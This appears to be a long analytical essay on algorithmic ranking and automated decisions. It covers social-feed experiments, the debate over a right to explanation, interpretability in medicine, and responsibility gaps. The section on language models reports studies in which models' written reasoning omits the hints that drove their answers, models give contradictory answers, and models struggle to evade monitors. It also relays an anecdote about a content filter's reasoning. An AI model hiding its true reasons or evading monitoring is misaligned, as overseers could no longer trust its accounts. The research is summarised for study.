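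Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

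Platforms already use some survey answers of this kind. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that including survey answers in a ranking can make users more likely to return. Platforms therefore have options besides time order and their current weights. The evidence on untrustworthy content is a good argument for ranking posts, but it doesn't show that a platform has chosen the right weights.

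### Effects on political attitudes

Guess and colleagues found that replacing the ranked feed with a time-ordered one changed what people saw but had no significant effect on polarization or other political attitudes after three months. Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. In the other experiment, summarized by Scimex, researchers removed reshared posts. Users saw 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news, and polarization didn't change significantly.

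#### Turning the ranking on

Those experiments started with people who already had a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied people who hadn't been using one. X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a time-ordered one, and about a quarter of the participants had chosen time order. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and paid them to stay on it. Some participants switched to the ranked feed, some switched away from it, and the others kept the feed they had.

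People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved toward more conservative opinions. Of those assigned to switch, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the ranking off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

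The researchers think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. People began following conservative activists they saw in the ranked feed, and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, then adds five activists from the ranked feed who each post 20 times a day. If she switches to time order, half of the 200 daily posts in her feed will come from those five activists.

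If this is right, an experiment that only switches ranking off will underestimate its influence. But people who chose time order were older, better educated and more interested in serious news than those who accepted the default. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, people who chose time order may have had a stronger wish to control what they read. The estimate for switching ranking on also comes from about 1,200 people, and the shift was concentrated among Republicans and independents.

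In the same experiment, volunteers ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in the chronological and ranked feeds. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked feed, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People who switched to the ranked feed were no less likely to follow news outlets, so their choices of whom to follow don't explain the smaller share of news.

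#### Moving particular posts

A browser extension can also change a feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find political posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic views. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, the extension left feeds unchanged. For the next seven, it moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

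Afterward, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer toward the opposing party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by 2.5. In brief surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the emotional effect had disappeared by the end. The study's most important number for unnoticed harm may be the 74.2% who said they had noticed nothing when asked whether the extension had affected their experience. The extension had moved an average of 85 posts a day down the feeds of people in the reduced-hostility group.

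The researchers compare the shift in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The shift is only about two points out of 100, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 for the reduced-hostility group. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between the parties.

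A longer and larger experiment had a similar but smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed an extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The team tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' own. One moved thoughtful posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

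Together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 points. Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which some would not consider an improvement. The data also only barely support the result. The team tested ten outcomes, and if the rankings affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test. However, all five rankings shifted polarization in the same direction, as Piccardi and colleagues' results would predict, which supports the finding.

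With less hostile feeds, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Adding news was one of the two ranking changes that clearly reduced polarization, but people who got it reported slightly worse experiences on average and knew no more about the news.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in what they changed and when they measured the result.

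| Study | Platform and period | Change to the feed | Feelings about political opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, late 2020 | Time order instead of ranking, three months | No significant change |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | None; people rated tweets from both feeds | Worse immediately after ranked tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranking switched on or off, seven weeks | No significant change |
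| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added, seven days | About 2 points warmer or colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–2025 | Five alternative rankings, up to six months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |

Sorting a feed by time changes many things at once. In the Meta experiment, it showed people more political and untrustworthy content, but Facebook users also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate sources. If some of these changes make people more hostile and others make them less hostile, the effects could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of post, which makes an effect easier to detect.

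Some outcomes also change more easily than others. Someone who has disliked the other party for 20 years is unlikely to stop after a few weeks of seeing different posts, but may not yet have a settled opinion about a recent indictment. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinions on current events but not in party loyalty. Had they asked only about polarization, they would have reported that X's ranking had no political effect. The anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured faded within days, so Milli and colleagues, who asked people immediately after each tweet, may have measured feelings that wouldn't have lasted.

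Results also depend on the platform and the period. Politics is a large part of the conversation on X but a small part of what most people see on Facebook. X had a new owner in 2023, and Facebook was running emergency measures in late 2020. Either company may have changed its system since it was studied. Bagchi and colleagues note that researchers register their plans before an experiment but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed until the researchers leave.

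None of these experiments could test the effect that Facebook's staff had worried about in 2018. If a platform rewards outrage, publishers and politicians write angrier posts, and those posts reach everyone, including people whose feeds are in chronological order. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users leaves the writers' incentives as they were. The treatment and control groups would both see the angrier posts, so comparing them would miss much of the harm. The leaked documents are therefore compatible with the null results from 2020, because ranking could have made political writing nastier even if switching it off for three months did not change users' views.

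### What outsiders can learn from X's code

X has published more about how its feed works than its main competitors have, so it is a good test of whether openness helps. X, then called Twitter, first released its ranking code in 2023, and it released the code of a new system on January 20, 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes X's owner, Elon Musk, promising updates every four weeks with notes explaining the changes.

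Reading the new system's code reveals less than reading hand-written rules would. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), X replaced such rules with a model that scores posts based on a user's past behavior. The model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted from Grok, a model made by Musk's company xAI. A rule that ranks posts from a certain kind of account lower is visible in the code, but whatever a transformer has learned about newspapers is stored in its trained weights, and its code describes only how numbers pass through the network.

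X's notes to its May 15, 2026 update describe a version of the system that outsiders can run from start to finish (X, 2026). It comes with only a small model, and X did not release the weights it uses in practice, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an unsigned analysis written with the help of several language models. Someone who runs this version can see how the parts fit together, but its ranking of posts may not resemble anyone's actual feed. The analysis also found only two recorded sets of changes in the project's history, 16 weeks after the January release. X may have combined several updates into one, in which case readers can't tell when each change was made.

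Outsiders can see from the code that X tries to predict actions such as likes and blocks, and that it scores a post higher if the reader is likely to like it and lower if they are likely to block its author. This is enough to dispute the system's goal, for instance by asking whether a like is a good sign that a post was worth reading.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a few months after Twitter published its code in 2023, and they found the fall in news posts by collecting what volunteers saw. A ranking system can produce that result even if its code never mentions news. If people rarely reply to a newspaper's posts, the model will predict few replies, and the system will rank the posts lower.

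The editor of the town newspaper could use the same method. She could ask 30 readers who follow the paper to save the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, then count how many are hers. If her posts made up 3% of the time-ordered feeds and 0.5% of the ranked ones, she would know that the ranking was reducing her readership. She would still have to guess why, but she would have learned more about her own case than she could from the published code.

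## Whether people are owed reasons or only accuracy

By comparing readers' feeds, the newspaper's editor could learn that a ranking model was reducing her readership, but not why. Whether the platform owes her the reason is a moral question, and people who agree on every fact about how models err can still disagree about it. One view is that institutions owe people only the most accurate decisions available, while the other is that an institution can wrong someone by refusing to explain a decision, even an accurate one.

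Three invented cases help to test these views. In the first, software clears a woman's mammogram, and trials have shown that the software misses fewer cancers than radiologists do. In the second, an insurer refuses to pay for a man's spinal injection without giving a reason. The third is the earlier case of the repairman whose sewing-machine site drops to the third page of search results.

### Treatments nobody can explain

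In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends unexplained models by comparing them with unexplained treatments. His argument has four steps.

1. Patients care about a medical decision because of what it does to their health.
2. Tests can show that a method works even if nobody knows how it works.
3. Medical theories are often wrong, so a good explanation is weaker evidence than a good test.
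4. Insisting on explainable models sometimes means using less accurate ones, and patients pay for the difference.

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for half a century without knowing why it steadies mood, which supports step 2. For step 3, London points to radical mastectomy. Surgeons long preferred it to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, but trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol were getting cancer and dying at higher rates. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

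London would allow a model only for the particular tasks on which it has passed tests, including trials comparing it with ordinary care, and he wants audits to continue afterward. His position therefore doesn't support the use of untested black boxes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model on much weaker evidence than he would require.

One difficulty with Step 1 is that accuracy doesn't settle how to weigh different errors. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. With a strict threshold, the software finds 60 of the cancers and raises 200 false alarms. With a looser one, it finds 64 and raises 500. The strict threshold is more accurate (97.9% of women classified correctly, against 94.9%), but it misses four more cancers. Somebody has to decide whether finding those four cancers is worth frightening 300 more healthy women. A woman can reasonably ask for the reasons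 behind that choice even if she doesn't care how the software reads an image.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* challenges step 4 by arguing that doctors may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that a model does no good if doctors ignore it. Suppose a black box flags 90 of 100 cancers that doctors would otherwise miss, and doctors act on 60% of its flags, so they catch 54. If an interpretable model flags only 85 but doctors act on 80% of its flags, they catch 68. These numbers are invented, and the argument works only if the interpretable model deserves the extra trust.

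The most useful reply to the drug analogy is to identify what makes unexplained drugs acceptable. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, names three conditions: researchers can measure whether the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Models used outside medicine often fail to meet these conditions. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts another arrest will never learn whether the defendant would have been arrested if released. The conditions can also fail in medicine, for example when an insurer's vendor earns money from refusals and so has interests that conflict with the patient's.

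### Whether critics hold machines to a double standard

Human decisions are also hard to explain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more of software than any judge or loan officer could provide. They quote a researcher who says people checking credit applications rely heavily on how much they like the applicant in the first few seconds. The officer will later give a respectable reason and may sincerely believe it. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes the same point about people in general, arguing that, for all we know, one process in the brain produces a decision and another produces the explanation.

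Zerilli and colleagues object in particular to a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee. The committee thought it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, even if that meant delaying its use. No human decision-maker could meet that standard if a full explanation has to cover what happened inside the brain.

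Zerilli and colleagues favor some right to an explanation, but dispute what form it should take. Suppose Mary stays home on Saturday night and explains that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Her explanation is better for leaving out the billions of neurons involved. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behavior, by beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of software should stay at a similar level, for example by identifying which factors counted most or what change would have reversed the result.

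In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise. One reason to doubt it is that two equally opaque decision-makers can leave people with very different protection. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that models used for hiring or lending mostly replace offices. An office has written rules, files and somebody who hears complaints. A loan officer's private motives matter less if a supervisor can compare her stated reason with the applicant's file.

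#### Offices that are opaque themselves

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2026) describes bureaucracy as both a remedy for opacity and a source of it. A ruler who can't be everywhere appoints officials. Soon nobody can follow what all the officials do, so the state adds specialists, auditors and courts to check them, and these are hard to follow too. Schliesser thinks language models speed up this process by replacing steps that somebody could have inspected.

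Schliesser worries most about learning from failure. After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and may rebuild the wreckage in a hangar to find the cause. He sees no equivalent for a language model used deep within an administrative process. One reader, D. S. Battistoli, replied that bureaucracy and language models differ more than Schliesser allows, because a ruler can send an auditor to ask officials what they did, but no auditor can trace how a language model produced its output.

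Battistoli is right that officials can answer questions, though they may forget or lie. But an auditor with the right records can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official's. Whether a model or an office is easier to investigate therefore depends on what records each institution has kept, and without records both are equally hard to investigate.

#### A case for asking more of machines

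Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the flight software a wrong reading of the plane's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. Someone taking the intentional stance would say the software "believed" the nose was too high. That description is useless to an engineer, who needs to know that the design relied on one sensor. Boeing could redesign its software in a way that nobody can redesign a pilot's brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this greater control brings greater responsibility.

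They also doubt that a readable account always exists. An image classifier may depend on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅,

where each x is the color value of a pixel. No ordinary word describes this quantity, so no sentence about what the software "believes" would be true to the calculation.

The crash is good evidence that investigators need access to a system's design, but weaker evidence that passengers do. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves treat the higher standard as a default that could be set aside where it would prevent a breakthrough by a powerful but opaque model.

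Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the double standard to a false belief that we understand how other people decide. If they are right, one remedy would be to hold people to a higher standard. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) compares AI with specialists instead. Someone in the path of a hurricane acts sensibly by leaving home on a meteorologist's advice, even without understanding the forecast. Ross thinks transparency mostly serves to show that a system deserves trust, so other evidence could take its place. This argument fits the mammogram well, because the trials provide such evidence, as the meteorologist's record does, but it fits the denied injection badly, because the man has no such record to go on.

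### Reasons as protection

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, or show that anyone has misapplied them. Vredenburgh compares him with teachers in Washington, D.C., which introduced a scoring model in 2009 and used it to help decide whom to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores.

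K. lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes corrected. Her argument for a right to explanation is as follows.

1. People have a serious interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them that they can't avoid.
2. They can't exercise it without knowing the rules and the reasons for them.
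3. Institutions can supply this information at a tolerable cost.

Evidence of wrongdoing may not be enough for someone to challenge a decision, contrary to one possible objection to step 2. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs that used personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent who can do that. A person who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score still may not know that the employer was treating it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She needs to know the employer's reason for using the score before she can challenge it.

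Step 3 is harder. A short explanation may leave out what matters, and a complete one may be too long to use. Writing an individual explanation for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh therefore requires only a general account of the rules and why they are appropriate, along with free expert help in using it.

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scandal, shows how useful a general explanation of a system can be. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She honestly reports no income while she is out of work and receives benefits. The software divides her $26,000 by 26, assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, and sends her a bill. She and every other seasonal worker could understand what had gone wrong from one sentence about averaging. But Robodebt used simple arithmetic,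 and a learned model may have no rule that anyone could state in a sentence.

#### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar starts from power instead of the individual's plans. He argues that software now helps to govern people, because it sets and enforces the norms by which institutions work. Power over others is acceptable only if those who hold it use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to use it. Accurate results help meet only the first of these conditions. People have reason to remove even a wise and kind dictator who gets good results.

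To show why power has to be open to view, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. A warden tells you to pick up some litter. The town did appoint her, but neither of you can prove it, so it is hard to see why you should obey. Lazar concludes that authority depends partly on people being able to confirm it.

He wants a less technical explanation than one might expect. Citizens should be able to learn which rules an institution applies, what data its model learned from, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and which people are responsible. Institutions owe this mainly to the public as a whole. They need to be able to explain a decision when asked, but they don't have to explain every decision in advance.

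In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject most versions of such a right. They argue that explanations are usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or worse than other ways of getting what people want from an explanation. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social science. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right.

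### Three cases and three answers

Whether such cases are rare depends on the field. The three test cases differ in ways that both sides consider important.

| | Cleared mammogram | Refused injection | Lost search ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the result? | Yes, by counting later cancers | Yes, if independent clinicians review the file | Partly, by asking raters to compare pages |
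| Do the parties want the same thing? | Mostly | Often not | Google and searchers mostly do; the site's owner may not |
| What could the person do with a reason? | Little, unless it concerns women like her | Send a missing record or contest the refusal | Improve the site, or game the ranking |

For the mammogram, validated accuracy matters most. If the software had flagged a spot, a biopsy would have checked it. Because it cleared her, the woman depends entirely on the evidence that it rarely misses cancers. Knowing which pixels mattered wouldn't help her, but if she were warned that the software misses more cancers in dense breasts, she could ask for another kind of scan. A trial can supply the information she most needs, which is about the software's errors, without anyone having to work out how it reaches its results.

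The refused injection calls for a specific reason even on the accuracy view. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 refusals and 950 are correct. Nobody can tell which 50 are wrong without comparing the reason for each refusal with the medical records. If the insurer writes that a patient hasn't tried physical therapy and he has, his doctor can send the notes. Here an explanation helps improve accuracy. The cost can't be prohibitive, since Medicare already requires its vendors to explain refusals in detail. A post on Verfassungsblog suggests holding official decisions made with AI to the standard that already applies to human ones, which requires the agency to explain them in ordinary language and remain fully responsible. That standard seems right for insurers as well.

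Search is the hardest case. The repairman has no claim to a place on the first page, and a ranking that moves him down may serve searchers better. Vredenburgh's argument applies to him only if he can't realistically avoid Google, which is plausible given how few US searches go through any other engine. But a detailed explanation of his ranking would also help spammers manipulate the results. Lazar thinks that when each decision matters modestly but all of them together shape public life, explaining the system is more urgent than explaining single results. On that view, Google would owe the public its general criteria and evidence on how it treats small sites, and might owe the repairman only a broad reason.

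So the same answer doesn't fit healthcare, search ranking and news feeds. The person affected by a decision has a greater need for a reason that someone else can check when outsiders are less able to test the decision and when the decision-maker gains more from getting it wrong. Someone could object that this principle conveniently adjusts to whatever each industry can manage, but the same consideration applies in all three cases.

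### What explanations do for doctors

A right to an explanation is worth little if the explanation doesn't help anyone notice a mistake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 457 US hospital clinicians notice mistakes. Each clinician read cases, with chest X-rays, based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

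The clinicians then saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. The table gives the percentage-point change from 73.0%.

| | No explanation | Heat map |
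|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than a standard model improved it. In principle, a map highlighting something irrelevant to pneumonia should have warned the clinicians, but it recovered only about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy. The plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The study was also an online survey, and doctors might look more carefully with a patient in front of them. Still, even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

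A later experiment with a different design, *Care to Explain?* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Drew Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which either highlighted part of the image or showed similar earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw highlighting were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Compared with showing similar cases, highlighting made good advice more persuasive but did not protect physicians from bad advice. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how physicians would have done without one.

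### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Heat maps are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that such methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A map may highlight the lower part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to fluid there, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. The doctor assumes it responded to whatever she would have looked for herself, and becomes more confident than she should be.

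The map also comes from a second method that can itself fail, and the doctor can't tell when it has. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough testing instead, much as London would. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults across many cases, as in the chest X-ray studies that exposed shortcuts. A researcher who examines thousands of maps can see that a model keeps responding to text in the corner of the image, whereas a doctor has only one map and little time to study it.

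In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it explains, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace it. If an insurer explains its refusals with a simpler model that agrees with the real one 90% of the time, 1,000 of 10,000 patients will get an explanation of a decision the real model didn't make. Even where the two models agree, they may have used different facts.

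Rudin instead proposes using a model that people can follow from the start. She compares COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that courts use to predict new arrests, with a short list of rules learned from data. The list predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, or has more than three earlier offenses at any age. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from a Florida county. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats men and women differently, and may well object to that.

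#### What interpretability costs

Evidence from medicine suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small when the data come in tables. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, the older method behind Epic's first sepsis model. The two performed equally well on average across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, and machine learning looked better only in comparisons with a higher risk. The finding is weaker support for Rudin than it seems, because a regression with hundreds of inputs is also hard to follow. It is also only an average, and Epic's more complex second sepsis model was clearly better than the first.

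Opaque models still do better on images and language. Nobody has written a short list of rules that reads mammograms as well as a neural network, and a language model built to be interpretable, such as Steerling-8B, still trails slightly. So Rudin's advice suits the insurer better than the screening program. An insurer's coverage criteria are already written down, so it has little excuse for using a model whose decisions can't be checked against them.

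A readable model can reveal a dangerous rule that would be hard to find in an opaque one. In a well-known study from the 1990s, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia better than logistic regression did. But a simpler, readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. The researchers set the neural network aside because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

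Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age, plus some for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect and correct each one. It performed at least as well as a random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.85.

London reads the asthma story differently. In his view, the model correctly predicted who would die under ordinary care, and the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question, who needs care. A hospital that defined the task precisely and tested the model on that task would have avoided the danger. He is right about the remedy, but somebody has to notice that the two questions differ. The difference was easy to see in the asthma rule but not in the model's accuracy on past patients.

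Readable models can also mislead. Lipton notes that the weight a model gives to flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Suppose older people get more vaccinations and also catch more flu. A model that leaves out age will make the vaccine look harmful, and its owner can read the weight correctly and still draw a false conclusion about the vaccine.

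Seeing how a model works may also lead people to rely on it too much. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at catching its large mistakes, perhaps because the numbers distracted them from an odd feature of the apartment. The participants were amateurs, so a radiologist or an auditor might do better with a model in their own field.

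### When a language model gives its reasons

Language models can produce fluent explanations of their answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Such text would provide the ordinary reasons Zerilli and colleagues want, if it matches what drives the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path inside the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match those internal steps.

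*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that didn't mention the hint.

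The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and argued well each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model scored very differently in the two studies, so "faithfulness" isn't a single quantity, and newer models may score differently on both tests.

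A model's written reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it to do the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on tasks too hard to solve without writing out the steps. A commenter on Schliesser's 2026 essay describes a language model that approved romantic scenes while working as a content filter. According to its written reasoning, the instructions asked only about explicit sex, which suggested how to reword them. If the new wording changes the results, the stated reason was probably the real one. This is only one anecdote, but treating a stated reason as a hypothesis and testing it is a sound method.

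Now suppose the insurer uses a language model to screen requests and write its refusal letters. The man's letter says that his scan shows no pressure on a nerve. His doctor can check that claim against the scan, regardless of what produced the refusal, and if the claim is false, the insurer's stated reason no longer holds. But neither the man nor his doctor can tell from the letter whether the model would have approved the same request for a younger man. Someone would have to change the age in the file and run the model again to find out.

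## Who answers for a delegated decision

If that test showed that the model treats older patients differently, the next problem would be finding someone responsible for correcting it. According to premise 6, nobody is effectively answerable for such errors.

Suppose the patient who scored 52 takes a drug that slows the heart. Her pulse didn't rise when she became infected, so the model scored her too low, no alert went out, and she needed a second operation. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody clearly assigns or carries out the responsibilities for clinical AI, which can happen even where plenty of law applies.

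| Form of accountability | What it covers | What happens in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Compensation for harm | She has to learn that a score existed, then prove carelessness or a defective product |
| Professional duty | Whether the nurse met the standards of her profession | The nurse followed the ward's procedure and had no alert |
| Institutional governance | How the hospital chose, tested and monitors the software | The hospital checked overall accuracy but not patients on heart drugs |
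| Regulation | Whether the product met the conditions for its sale and use | The software performs as its developer documented |

Everyone involved can reasonably defend what they did. The developer told the hospital that the model misses 40% of deteriorating patients. The hospital set the alert threshold at 60 because a lower one would have produced three times as many alerts, more than its nurses could handle. The nurse was with patients who had higher scores.

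Neither the developer nor the hospital was responsible for checking how well the model works for patients on this drug, and nobody was responsible for telling the patient that a model had passed her over. A hospital could fix both problems by assigning those duties to someone, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, thought the problem went deeper than unassigned duties. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. For ordinary products, the operating instructions settle who had control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions can't settle this for a machine that keeps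 learning after its sale, because neither the manufacturer nor the owner can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The argument does not apply well to the ward software. Its developer trains a version and fixes the weights before the hospital installs it. People chose the proxy, the threshold and the tests, and can explain those choices.

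Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias argues that the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm, having done the best anyone could. He may be right about blame, but the designers chose that balance of errors and can explain it to a healthy person who was told she had cancer. An institution can owe people an explanation and a remedy even when no employee did anything wrong. Facebook was answerable for its feed throughout the five months its engineers needed to trace a ranking fault.

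### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes the wrong person answers for a decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make mistakes, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started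 the trouble, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

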